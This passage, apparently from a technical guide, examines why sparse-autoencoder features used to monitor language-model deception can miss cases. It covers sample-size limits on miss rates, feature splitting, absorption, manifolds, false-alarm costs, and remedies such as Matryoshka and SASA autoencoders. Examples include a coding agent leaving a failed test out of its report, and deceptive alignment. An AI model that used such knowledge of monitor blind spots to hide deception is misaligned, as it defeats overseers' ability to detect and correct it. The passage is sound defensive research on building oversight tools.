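If the feature misses none of 300 positive examples, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1.0%. A single miss raises that limit to about 1.6%. If the 300 examples are divided evenly among fabrication, omission, concealment and strategic lying, each kind has only 75, so a developer who wants the 1% limit for all four needs about 1,200. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran at most 30 trials on any one model.

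The formula assumes independent examples, and it is easy to produce dependent ones with a language model. If the 300 positives are ten scenarios with thirty rewordings each, and the feature tends to catch or miss all the rewordings of a scenario together, the evidence is closer to ten examples than to 300, and the upper limit for ten is 26%.

The limit applies only to inputs like those tested, however many examples of the same sort are added. Testing a feature on three hundred lies from party games puts a limit on how often it misses lies in party games, but not on how often it misses a coding agent that leaves a failed test out of its report. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes a similar point from experiments on image data: features can detect an unfamiliar concept accurately and still cover only part of it, and nothing in the training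 objective guarantees fuller coverage.

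## Check whether the concept is split over several features

When a feature catches fabrications but misses omissions, another feature in the same dictionary may do the reverse. This is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary has several narrower features in place of a smaller dictionary's one broad feature. If splitting explains the misses, the developer can often repair the monitor by finding the other features and watching them too.

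*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* puts this in set notation. If $\theta$ is the set of inputs on which the broad feature is active, and $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ are the sets for the narrow ones, then

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

The narrow features together cover the cases the broad one covered, with almost no overlap, so their recalls add up. Three narrow features with recalls of 40%, 35% and 15% together catch 90% of the cases, but a developer who tracks only the best one catches 40%.

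### Why training splits a concept

A sparse autoencoder's training loss is the sum of its reconstruction error and a penalty on feature activity. Suppose the activation vector is $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ for a lie of fabrication and $\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}$ for a lie of omission. The shared part $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1, and the part that differs, $\mathbf{v}$, is perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$ and has length 0.5. An autoencoder could represent these two kinds of lie in at least three ways.

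| Features in the dictionary | Active on each lie | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad feature, $\mathbf{u}$ | 1 | 0.25 | $1.00\lambda$ |
| A broad feature $\mathbf{u}$, with $\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$ for detail | 2 | 0 | $1.50\lambda$ |
| Two narrow features, $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}$ | 1 | 0 | $1.12\lambda$ |

The narrow pair has a lower loss than the broad feature with details, and a lower loss than the broad feature alone when $\lambda$ is below about 2.1. The penalty also shrinks every activity slightly, which the table ignores, but the narrow pair still has the lowest loss when this is included. Neither feature in the narrow pair is active on both kinds of lie, although $\mathbf{u}$ is present in both.

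The narrow pair does need two features where the broad one needs a single feature. In a small dictionary, the second feature would probably reduce the loss more by representing some other concept, but a large dictionary has features to spare for the split. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty term, but the narrow pair still has an advantage there because it takes up only one of the $K$ places on each token.

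*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an extreme case in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower combined loss on an artificial distribution than the best possible dictionary of two features. A lower loss is therefore not evidence that the features match the concepts better.

Splitting does not show that the model lacks the general concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so a model could have a general direction for lying even if no autoencoder feature is active on all lies.

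### From base64 to San Francisco

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first described feature splitting in 2023, in a one-layer language model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* recounts that a smaller autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Larger autoencoders had separate features for digits in base64, letters in base64 and base64 that encoded ASCII text.

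Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing at a much larger scale in Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" feature in the dictionary of 1 million features became two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. The team found such relatives by looking for features whose decoder directions had a high cosine similarity. (Some groups of features in the larger dictionaries, such as one about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest.)

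Their code-error feature is a closer parallel to a deception feature. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid function inputs. Despite this range, the team wrote that they had not shown that it covered every form of error, and that they suspected there were many other features for different kinds of error.

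Abstract concepts may divide less neatly than a city does. The same team found that the area around a feature for inner conflict had regions that shaded into one another rather than clean clusters. One region covered balancing trade-offs, another opposing principles and legal conflict, and a third emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. I expect deception to look more like inner conflict than like San Francisco.

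Features can also express a concept jointly. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary without a New York City feature could still identify the city through two others, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". The concept is then present only when *both* are active, and an alarm triggered by either one would also flag Chicago and villages in upstate New York. Before combining features, the developer has to know whether each one indicates the concept alone or only together with the others.

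### The k-sparse test

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) counted how many features a concept is split over with a *k-sparse probe*, a linear probe that may use only $k$ features. They tested it on identifying a token's first letter, which is easy to label, using Gemma 2 and the Gemma Scope autoencoders.

1. Train a probe on the activities of all the features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
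2. Keep the $k$ features with the largest weights.
3. Train an ordinary probe on those $k$ features and record its F1 score.
4. Raise $k$ by one and repeat. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, count a split.

The letter "L" was clearly split in one dictionary of about 16,000 features, where feature 7112 was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". F1 jumped when the probe could use both features. For the letter "N", F1 hardly changed as $k$ grew. The team chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at cases like these, in which real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Among the dictionaries they tested, splits were more common in those with fewer active features per token.

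For deception, the developer can run the same test on the positives and close negatives already collected and divided up. However, the test's threshold can make it miss a split when one kind of deception is rare. Suppose the first feature has perfect precision and catches everything except omissions, which are 5% of the positives. With perfect precision, $F_1 = 2R/(1+R)$, so the feature's F1 is already 0.974. Adding a perfect omission feature raises F1 by only 0.026, which is below the threshold, so the test doesn't detect the split. The developer should therefore run the test with equal numbers of each kind of lie, or check recall for each kind.

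The test also misses very fine splits. If a concept were divided into 100 equal pieces, going from one piece to two would raise F1 by about 0.019, and every later step would add less. The test would never detect the split, even though the best single feature had a recall of 1%. A low F1 at $k=1$ that rises slowly as $k$ increases is therefore also a warning sign.

A jump in F1 can also wrongly suggest that deception is split over several features. The new feature may be active on, say, news reports about fraud, and have a *negative* weight that cancels false alarms from the first feature. The probe then becomes more precise, even though the new feature doesn't represent any part of deception. Checking whether recall rose, and on which examples, shows whether this has happened.

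### Why a visible split is the milder problem

Chanin and colleagues do not think a split like the one for "L" is necessarily a problem. Both features are easy to identify, and for some purposes two are more useful than one. A developer whose monitor had separate features for fabrication and omission would know what sort of lie to look for.

This depends on the test set containing every kind of deception that matters. If it has no examples of deception by omission, nothing in it would lead the probe to select the omission feature, and the split will go unnoticed. Absorption is harder to spot, because the missing cases activate features that seem to be about something else.

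Some researchers are trying to prevent splitting. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a training penalty for features that point in similar directions and are active together, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. With more capacity, its method still used between 6,500 and 7,000 components, while the number of features used by two relatives of the sparse autoencoder grew roughly in proportion to their dictionary size. Both results come from the methods' developers. The stable component count is encouraging, but it does not show that any one component covers a whole concept.

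### Concepts that fill more than one direction

Some concepts vary continuously rather than dividing into the manageable number of kinds assumed so far. The number of features an autoencoder splits such a concept into may depend little on the concept itself.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the activation vectors for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. Suppose that the circle has radius 1 and that a feature's encoder template, also of length 1, points at Wednesday. At an angle $\varphi$ from Wednesday, the feature's activity is

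$$f = \text{ReLU}(\cos\varphi + b)$$

With an offset $b$ of zero, the feature is active on half the circle. With $b=-0.9$, it is active only within about 26 degrees of Wednesday on either side, which is one seventh of the circle, or one day. A positive offset would make it active on more than half the circle, but also on text that had nothing to do with days.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how autoencoders handle such shapes. They call the shapes *manifolds*, partly by convention and partly in the hope that the term fits. They distinguish three outcomes.

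- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of features spans the whole shape, and the same features are active everywhere on it.
- *Shattering*: each feature covers its own patch, and different features are rarely active together.
- *Dilution*: many overlapping features cover each patch, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

They first built artificial 128-dimensional vectors, each the sum of points from four of 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on them and measured how well a few well-chosen features could rebuild each shape. The autoencoders captured shapes best when $K$ was close to four, the number of shapes in each vector. At lower values, they spread each shape over features that also represented other shapes. At higher values, they used many redundant features.

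The team then trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 33,000 or 66,000 features. They tested concepts such as colour, temperature, age and date, mostly with simple template sentences. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well after they outnumbered the dimensions it occupied, which is a characteristic sign of dilution. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some features that followed the final digit, and so became active once a decade, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who saw only the top examples for one of these features would have trouble guessing that it was part of a representation of time.

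Neither this study nor any other discussed here shows that deception forms a manifold. But deception comes in degrees, from a flattering exaggeration to outright fraud, and if the model represents that range as a curve, a feature might respond most strongly in the middle. It would then be active on exaggerations and inactive on the worst lies. A threshold makes sense only if the feature's activity rises with the severity of the deception, so a developer should test the feature on lies of graded severity and plot its activity against severity.

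The patches of a manifold can also be hard to find. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping features, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. Similarity between decoder directions, which had worked for San Francisco, failed to recover the groups. Two measures of which features are active together did much better. One was simply how often a feature is active given that another is. The other was an *Ising model*, borrowed from physics, which sets $s_i$ to $+1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is silent, and fits

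$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how common a feature is. $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features after accounting for the other features. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. A strong link of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same shape. Negative links count because neighbouring patches of a shattered concept exclude each other.

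Nine features are a small sample for choosing a method. But in a wider search without labels, the Ising model recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new group for uncertainty in scientific measurement. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of search a workaround, because features that respond to several unrelated things blur the groups. For a deception monitor, finding no similar decoder directions is weak evidence that no other features represent part of the same concept.

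### How finely safety concepts divide

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, and catalogued 1,758 features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. Pornography alone accounts for 309, from five layers of the model. The labels on these features include the addresses of adult websites, slang for sex workers and tags for Chinese adult content.

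To find candidate features, Weng and colleagues wrote pairs of queries that differed in one respect. For example, one query might describe a photograph of a girl in revealing clothes, and the other the same photograph with modest clothes. They kept a feature if its precision was above 75% and its recall above 20% on one of more than 70 categories. They set the recall threshold low because they expected each feature to represent a narrow part of its category, so a feature could miss almost 80% of the queries in its category and still be kept.

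The catalogue shows that a search for safety features can return hundreds of narrow ones, but the 309 for pornography are not necessarily 309 distinct parts of the concept. Some features may be near-duplicates from different layers. The team trained the autoencoders on text from these same four domains, which probably led to finer divisions. The count also depends heavily on how many features are allowed to be active on each token. The counts below are for one component of layer 17, with 20,480 features in every dictionary.

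| Features active per token ($K$) | Safety features found |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

The model and the four domains were the same in every row, so the number of features cannot depend on the concepts alone. The catalogue also does not show how many features a developer would need for deception. Its domains are broad topics, and Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment (a model pretending to behave well while pursuing other aims) among the concerns it does not yet cover.

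Even a long list of features can miss instances of a concept. Weng and colleagues took three features associated with pornographic websites and asked the model about the main function of 20 such sites, 50 times each. The features were barely active for OnlyFans, so an alarm on all three would have missed it, even though the model confidently classed it as an adult site. They suggest that the model may rely on other features for OnlyFans, or may associate it only weakly with explicit content.

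### What it costs to watch every piece

Suppose that the developer finds twelve pieces of deception and raises an alarm whenever any of them is active. Each is wrongly active on 0.5% of honest inputs, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm on an honest input is

$$1 - (1-0.005)^{12} \approx 5.8\%$$

That means about 580 false alarms among the 9,900 honest transcripts in the earlier example, compared with about 50 for a single feature. With 309 features, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 79%, which would make the alarm useless.

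The twelve features' combined false-alarm rate is at most 6%, whether or not they are independent. It reaches 6% only if no two of them ever raise a false alarm on the same input, and it falls to 0.5% if they always do so together. The rate for a set of deception features is probably in between, since a news report about fraud could activate several at once.

In return, the developer gets higher recall. If the twelve features together catch 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts instead of 70, only 5 of the roughly 9,330 transcripts that none of them flag are deceptive, or about 0.05%, down from 0.3%. Whether this is worth reading more than 500 extra honest transcripts depends on who has to read them and how bad a missed deception would be.

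Raising the thresholds would reduce the false alarms. For the combined rate to return to 0.5%, each feature could be wrongly active on only about 0.04% of honest inputs. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes more than 7,000 honest examples with no false alarms. Stricter thresholds also miss some deceptive inputs that the old ones caught, so the developer would have to measure the recall of the whole set again at the new thresholds, on fresh deceptive examples.

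## Check whether narrower features have absorbed part of the concept

A developer may find every feature that looks related to deception and still miss deceptive inputs that activate none of them. One possible cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature doesn't activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature represents the general feature's direction there. The specific feature has its own label, such as "phishing", so a developer reading the labels would not know that it also represents part of "deception".

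The general feature still responds to most kinds of deception and appears to capture the whole concept, but it doesn't respond to the cases that a narrower feature has absorbed.

### Why silence lowers the loss

Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction for deception in general and $\mathbf{s}$ the direction for whatever is specific to phishing. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. Phishing always involves deception, so $\mathbf{s}$ never occurs without $\mathbf{g}$, but $\mathbf{g}$ often occurs alone. The activation vector is $\mathbf{g}$ for an ordinary lie and $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ for phishing.

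A readable dictionary would give each direction its own feature. Phishing would then activate both features at 1, for a sparsity penalty of $1+1=2$. A single merged feature pointing along $(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct the phishing vector with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to $\sqrt{2}$.

| Input | Penalty with separate features | Penalty with absorption |
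|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie, $\mathbf{g}$ | $1.00\lambda$ (general feature active) | $1.00\lambda$ (general feature active) |
| Phishing, $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ | $2.00\lambda$ (both active) | $1.41\lambda$ (merged feature active, general feature silent) |

The reconstruction is exact in all four cells, so absorption has the lower loss if the training data contain any phishing.

The general feature can fall silent on phishing without any change to its decoder direction. If its encoder template is $\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s}$ and its offset is zero, its activity on an ordinary lie is 1, and on phishing it is

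$$(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s})\cdot(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The decoder direction is still exactly $\mathbf{g}$. A developer who compared it with a deception probe would find a perfect match, and steering with it would work too.

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reach this state gradually. They give the general feature the template $\mathbf{g}-\delta\mathbf{s}$ and the specific one the decoder vector $\mathbf{s}+\delta\mathbf{g}$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction stays exact throughout. On a phishing input, the penalty is

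$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, meets no obstacle on the way. (Their own version ignores the length of the decoder vector, which makes the sum $2-\delta$ and the saving larger.)

Absorption also frees one of the $K$ places in a TopK autoencoder, much as splitting does. The same team trained a close relative of TopK on 12 artificial directions and found the same pattern.

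### The four-direction experiment

The derivation shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training produces it. To check, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activation vectors from four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first direction was present in 25% of the vectors and each of the others in 5%. They trained an autoencoder with exactly four features on 100 million of these vectors.

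As a control, they first made the four directions occur independently, and the autoencoder recovered each one perfectly with a single feature. They then made the second direction occur only when the first did, still in 5% of vectors. The first feature became active only when the first direction was present without the second, and the second feature's decoder became the sum of the two directions. The third and fourth directions were still independent, and their features still recovered them perfectly.

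The second direction is present in a fifth of the cases where the first is, so the first feature's recall falls from 100% to 80%. Its precision stays at 100%, so its top-activating examples would not reveal the change.

Real concepts vary in strength, which makes the gap less clear-cut. When the team let the strength of the first direction vary slightly, its feature was sometimes weakly active instead of inactive.

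| Strength of general direction | Strength of specific direction | Activity of general feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

Chanin and colleagues call this *partial absorption*. The merged feature adds its two directions in a fixed ratio, and the general feature makes up the difference. For a monitor, partial absorption can be as bad as full absorption. If the developer had set the threshold at 0.3 to avoid false alarms, the feature would count as inactive in each of the last three rows.

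Absorption can happen even when the specific concept only usually implies the general one. In another variant, the second direction occurred without the first in 5% of its appearances, and the first feature's activity still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. With a heavier sparsity penalty, the first feature in toy experiments of this kind does not activate at all when both are present. A feature for a topic that usually involves deception, such as get-rich-quick schemes, might therefore absorb part of a deception feature even though some text on the topic is honest.

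### "Short" starts with S

The same thing happens in real language models. Chanin and colleagues found a case in their first-letter tests on Gemma 2. They used a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 59 are active on each token.

Feature 6510 in this dictionary seems to stand for "starts with S". As a classifier for that property, it has an F1 of 0.81. In one prompt, it was active on every word in a series of S-words except "short". The model could spell "short", and a linear probe on the same activation vector also detected the S. The feature active on that token was 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", including "SHORT".

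The cosine similarity between 1085's decoder direction and the probe's direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for 6510. But 1085's activity on "short" was about five times the size of 6510's, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

To find out whether the model used that contribution, the team ran an *ablation*, setting one feature at a time to zero and measuring how the model's answer changed. The prompt listed a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of "short". The measure was the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing feature 1085 changed this measure by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by well under 0.5.

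Feature 1085 also carries the meaning of the word "short", so the loss of that meaning might have caused the ablation's effect. To test this, the team subtracted the component along the probe's direction from 1085's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, which then had no significant effect. The information that "short" starts with S had therefore passed through a small spelling component of a feature that anyone would have labelled "the word *short*".

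Feature 6510 was fairly typical. The team picked the best single feature for each letter in each Gemma Scope dictionary, and no dictionary did as well on average as the linear probes. Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. Features in the sparsest dictionaries may therefore look the most convincing, but their failure to fire is the weakest evidence that the concept is absent.

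### How to count absorption

To see how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an *absorption rate*. For each letter, they proceeded as follows.

1. Use a $k$-sparse probe to find the main feature for the letter, or several if the letter is split.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these features are silent but a linear probe gives the right answer.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of every active feature on those tokens.
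4. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens with the letter that the linear probe classifies correctly}}$$

The team chose both cut-offs by looking at examples. They report that the exact values matter little, as long as the first is between 0 and 0.05 and the second is between 0.5 and 3.0.

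They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number they trained themselves on two other small models, some with a sparsity penalty and some with TopK. The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, and it varied a good deal between letters.

Chanin and colleagues consider their absorption rate an underestimate for three reasons. It counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption. It also requires one feature to clearly dominate, so it misses cases where two or more features share the absorbed direction. Finally, the measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2's smallest model. By then the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will write its answer, so removing something from the word itself no longer changes the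 answer. The team expects absorption to continue in those layers.

A feature can also be poor despite a low absorption rate. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens, the main feature misses 150 of them, and 40 of those misses meet all the conditions for absorption. The absorption rate is 4%, but the feature has missed 15% of the tokens. The rate estimates only the misses caused by absorption, while any miss can undermine a claim that the concept is absent because the feature is inactive.

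### A second metric, and whether it overcounts

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, adapted the metric so that it works at every layer and also detects partial and shared absorption. It does without ablation. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, it measures how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. If $\mathbf{w}$ is that direction, the share contributed by feature $j$ is

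$$\text{share}_j = \frac{f_j\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{w})}{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}}$$

If the main features are weak or silent and other features have a large share, the metric counts absorption.

Karvonen and colleagues applied their tests to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Absorption increased in every type when the number of features rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, though only slightly in the Matryoshka type. It decreased with a higher L0, meaning more features active at once. One type consistently had less absorption than another, even though its reconstruction was worse. A developer who picks the autoencoder with the smallest reconstruction error may therefore be picking one whose features have larger gaps.

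The new share-based metric shows that a feature points partly along the concept's direction, but not that the model uses that part. Jakub Dvořák, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, argues that this difference matters for concepts other than spelling. He applied both metrics to whether a token begins with a capital letter. The share-based metric found a single dominant substitute feature for 12% of the tokens he examined, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation metric found none among 727 candidate tokens on a smaller Gemma 2 model and 273 on a larger one.

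He ruled out some simple explanations. The larger model recognised capitals 91% of the time, so it could do the task, and the ablation metric did detect absorption for spelling at the same layer. He also made the spelling task harder until the model's accuracy was about the same as for capitals, and some absorption remained.

This is one person's blog post about one property in one family of models, and Dvořák acknowledges these limits. The confidence intervals for the 12% and 3% figures overlap slightly. His results also show a weakness in the ablation metric. As the model's spelling accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, absorption measured by ablation rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the share-based figure stayed near 60%. If a model is bad at reporting a concept, the ablation metric will show little absorption of it, regardless of the autoencoder.

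Even if Dvořák is right, his result does little to justify treating an inactive feature as evidence that the concept is absent. In the original metric, a candidate is a token that the main features missed. If his candidates are of the same kind, the two metrics differ in how they account for the misses. He suspects that the autoencoder spreads capitalisation over several features, none of which dominates. A monitor that tracked only the main feature would still miss those tokens.

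### From spelling to weekdays and fruit

Nearly all measurements of absorption concern spelling, but it evidently affects concepts with meaning too. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, used ordinary text to measure it for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours, languages and animals. Of the standard autoencoders they trained on GPT-2, the best had a mean absorption of 46.4%. This figure is the average share of each concept's representation carried by features other than the main ones, not the share of examples on which the main features were inactive.

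In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" to mean nearly the opposite of its meaning here. The features for "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction, so the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear.

They work out when this pays. Each member of the family is the shared direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$, and $k$ members are present at once. With a fixed cost $\lambda$ for each active feature, representing the members separately costs $\lambda k$. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared direction is cheaper when

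$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two members present, for example, the tipping point is $\lambda = 0.5$.

Zhang and colleagues state in an appendix that their theory does not predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured. Their kind of absorption would be almost desirable for an inactivity claim. If a dictionary had a deception feature but no separate phishing feature, it would lose some detail, but the deception feature could still be active on phishing. Anyone who cites an "absorption" figure in a safety argument should therefore check which kind of absorption it refers to.

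### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-tested remedy is the *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Its features have a fixed order, and training requires several reconstructions of each activation vector: one from a small first group of features, another from a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The reconstruction part of the loss is the sum

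$$\sum_{m}|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m|^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features.

To see why this helps, suppose that the first group contains the general deception feature and the phishing feature comes later. If the general feature is active on a phishing input, the first reconstruction is missing only $\mathbf{s}$, and its squared error is 1. If the general feature is inactive because of absorption, the first reconstruction is missing the whole input, and the error is 2. Absorption still lowers the penalty by $0.59\lambda$, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it has the lower loss of the two only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

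Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, showed absorption in a toy model where specific directions always appeared with a general one. In a standard autoencoder, the general feature stopped firing whenever a specific one was active, but the Matryoshka version avoided this. On Gemma 2, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption of the seven autoencoder types at the usual levels of sparsity. Above an L0 of about 200, they were often no better than the others.

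Matryoshka sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than standard ones with the same number of active features. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the extra reconstructions also make training take more computation, and that the features can still be redundant or mix several concepts.

The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders may not carry over to every model. Dalili and Mahdavi compared autoencoders on GPT-2, including a Matryoshka autoencoder, and found that BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, had the least complete absorption of first letters among the standard types.

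The protection may also fail for rare concepts, because it works only if the general feature belongs to an earlier group than the specific one. If both first appear in the same group, every reconstruction that includes one can also use the other, and the original incentive for absorption returns. Martin-Linares and Ling note that the early groups tend to hold broad and frequent features. Deception is broad but probably infrequent in most training text, so its feature could easily end up in a late group along with those for phishing and insider trading.

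### Feature hedging

A narrow dictionary can fail in a different way, by blending two concepts into one feature. If it has room for only one feature and two concepts often occur together, the direction with the lowest squared error lies between them. The same can happen in the first group of a Matryoshka autoencoder, which is narrow by design. In the four-direction experiment, the specific direction was present in a fifth of the cases where the general direction was, so the best single direction leans about 13 degrees away from the general concept towards the specific one.

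Chanin and two co-authors named this *feature hedging* in 2025 and linked it to narrow autoencoders and correlated concepts. Dvořák suspects it in the case of capital letters. Zhang and colleagues call it complementary to absorption. Widening a dictionary gives more room for absorption, while narrowing it forces more mixing.

Hedging would probably first harm a monitor by causing false alarms. If a deception feature also partly represents money because the two often occur together, honest text about money will activate it slightly. If the developer raises the threshold to exclude that text, the monitor will also miss some weak cases of deception that have nothing to do with money. A lower absorption score therefore doesn't by itself show that a Matryoshka feature has better recall. The developer has to measure recall again on the same labelled examples and at the same false-alarm rate.

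### Tied weights and groups of directions

Absorption needs an encoder template that differs from the decoder direction, so one remedy is to make the two equal, which researchers call *tying the weights*. The general feature's template must then be $\mathbf{g}$, and since $\mathbf{g}\cdot(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}) = 1$, the feature is active on phishing unless a large negative offset or a TopK rule suppresses it. In toy experiments, tying removed absorption completely, even when ten directions had to share nine dimensions, though in that case the reconstruction was no longer exact. A real language model packs in far more directions, and these experiments don't show how much tying would reduce reconstruction quality there.

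Dalili and Mahdavi built an autoencoder, SASA, that uses groups of directions instead of single ones. Each group is active or inactive as a whole. A group for weekdays can represent the differences between Monday and Tuesday without a separate feature for each day. In their main comparison on GPT-2, SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active on each token.

| Measure | SASA | Best standard autoencoder |
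|---|---|---|
| First letters, complete absorption | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Ten concept families, mean absorption | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automatic interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The last two rows show the drawback. The interpretability score measures how well a written description predicts when a unit is active, and a group that covers several related things is harder to describe.

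The family figures somewhat overstate SASA's advantage, because the researchers compared a group of six SASA directions with single features from the other autoencoders. When they reduced the groups to two directions, family absorption rose to 43.4%, almost as high as the best standard result. The first-letter figures are a fairer comparison because the researchers scored single directions for every model. SASA still had less than half the absorption there, but 8.7% is high for an argument that needs 99% recall.

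### Testing a deception feature

Chanin and colleagues say developers need to know whether a feature tracks the whole of a concept such as deceptive behaviour, but they measured absorption only for first letters. Later studies add capital letters and everyday categories such as weekdays. None of these studies measured absorption for deception, so the claim that absorption leaves gaps in a deception feature is an inference.

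It is reasonable to infer that narrower features absorb part of a deception feature, because absorption requires only that one concept usually implies another, and deception has many specific forms. The inference also assumes that the model represents those forms as a shared direction plus something specific to each, which nobody has established. Absorption could explain the silent features in the Secret Agenda study, but so could wrong labels. We have no basis for applying absorption rates from letters or weekdays to deception.

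A developer can look for absorption directly, using the deceptive examples that the tracked feature missed.

1. Train a linear probe for deception on other examples, and keep the missed examples that it classifies correctly.
2. For each one, calculate the share that every active feature contributes along the probe's direction.
3. Repeat the calculation with random directions, as Dvořák did, to see how large a share can arise by chance.
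4. Set the features with the largest shares to zero and see whether the model's behaviour changes, for instance its answer when asked whether its last statement was true.

If one feature dominates and the model's answer depends on it, absorption is the likely explanation. If many features each have a small share, the concept is more likely spread across them. If the shares of all the active features add up to much less than the whole, part of the concept is probably missing from the reconstruction.

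The probe is the weak point of this check. The first step discards every example the probe misses, and Moustafa and colleagues found that a deception probe could catch most lies of one kind and almost none of another. A probe that had partly learned to recognise talk of finance would also make a stock-market feature look as if it had absorbed part of the concept when it had not.

Comparing the feature's encoder template with its decoder direction is not a reliable substitute for these checks, because absorption may make the two differ only slightly. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the difference might help to detect absorption, but warn that it could have other causes. In the simple derivation above, the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.71. But if the specific direction is five times as strong as the general one, a template of $\mathbf{g}-0.2\,\mathbf{s}$ is enough to silence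 the general feature, because $1-0.2\times5=0$, and its similarity with the decoder direction is 0.98. The median similarity was 0.94 among the features that Zhang and colleagues examined in Pythia-160M, a small research model, so a gap this small would not stand out.

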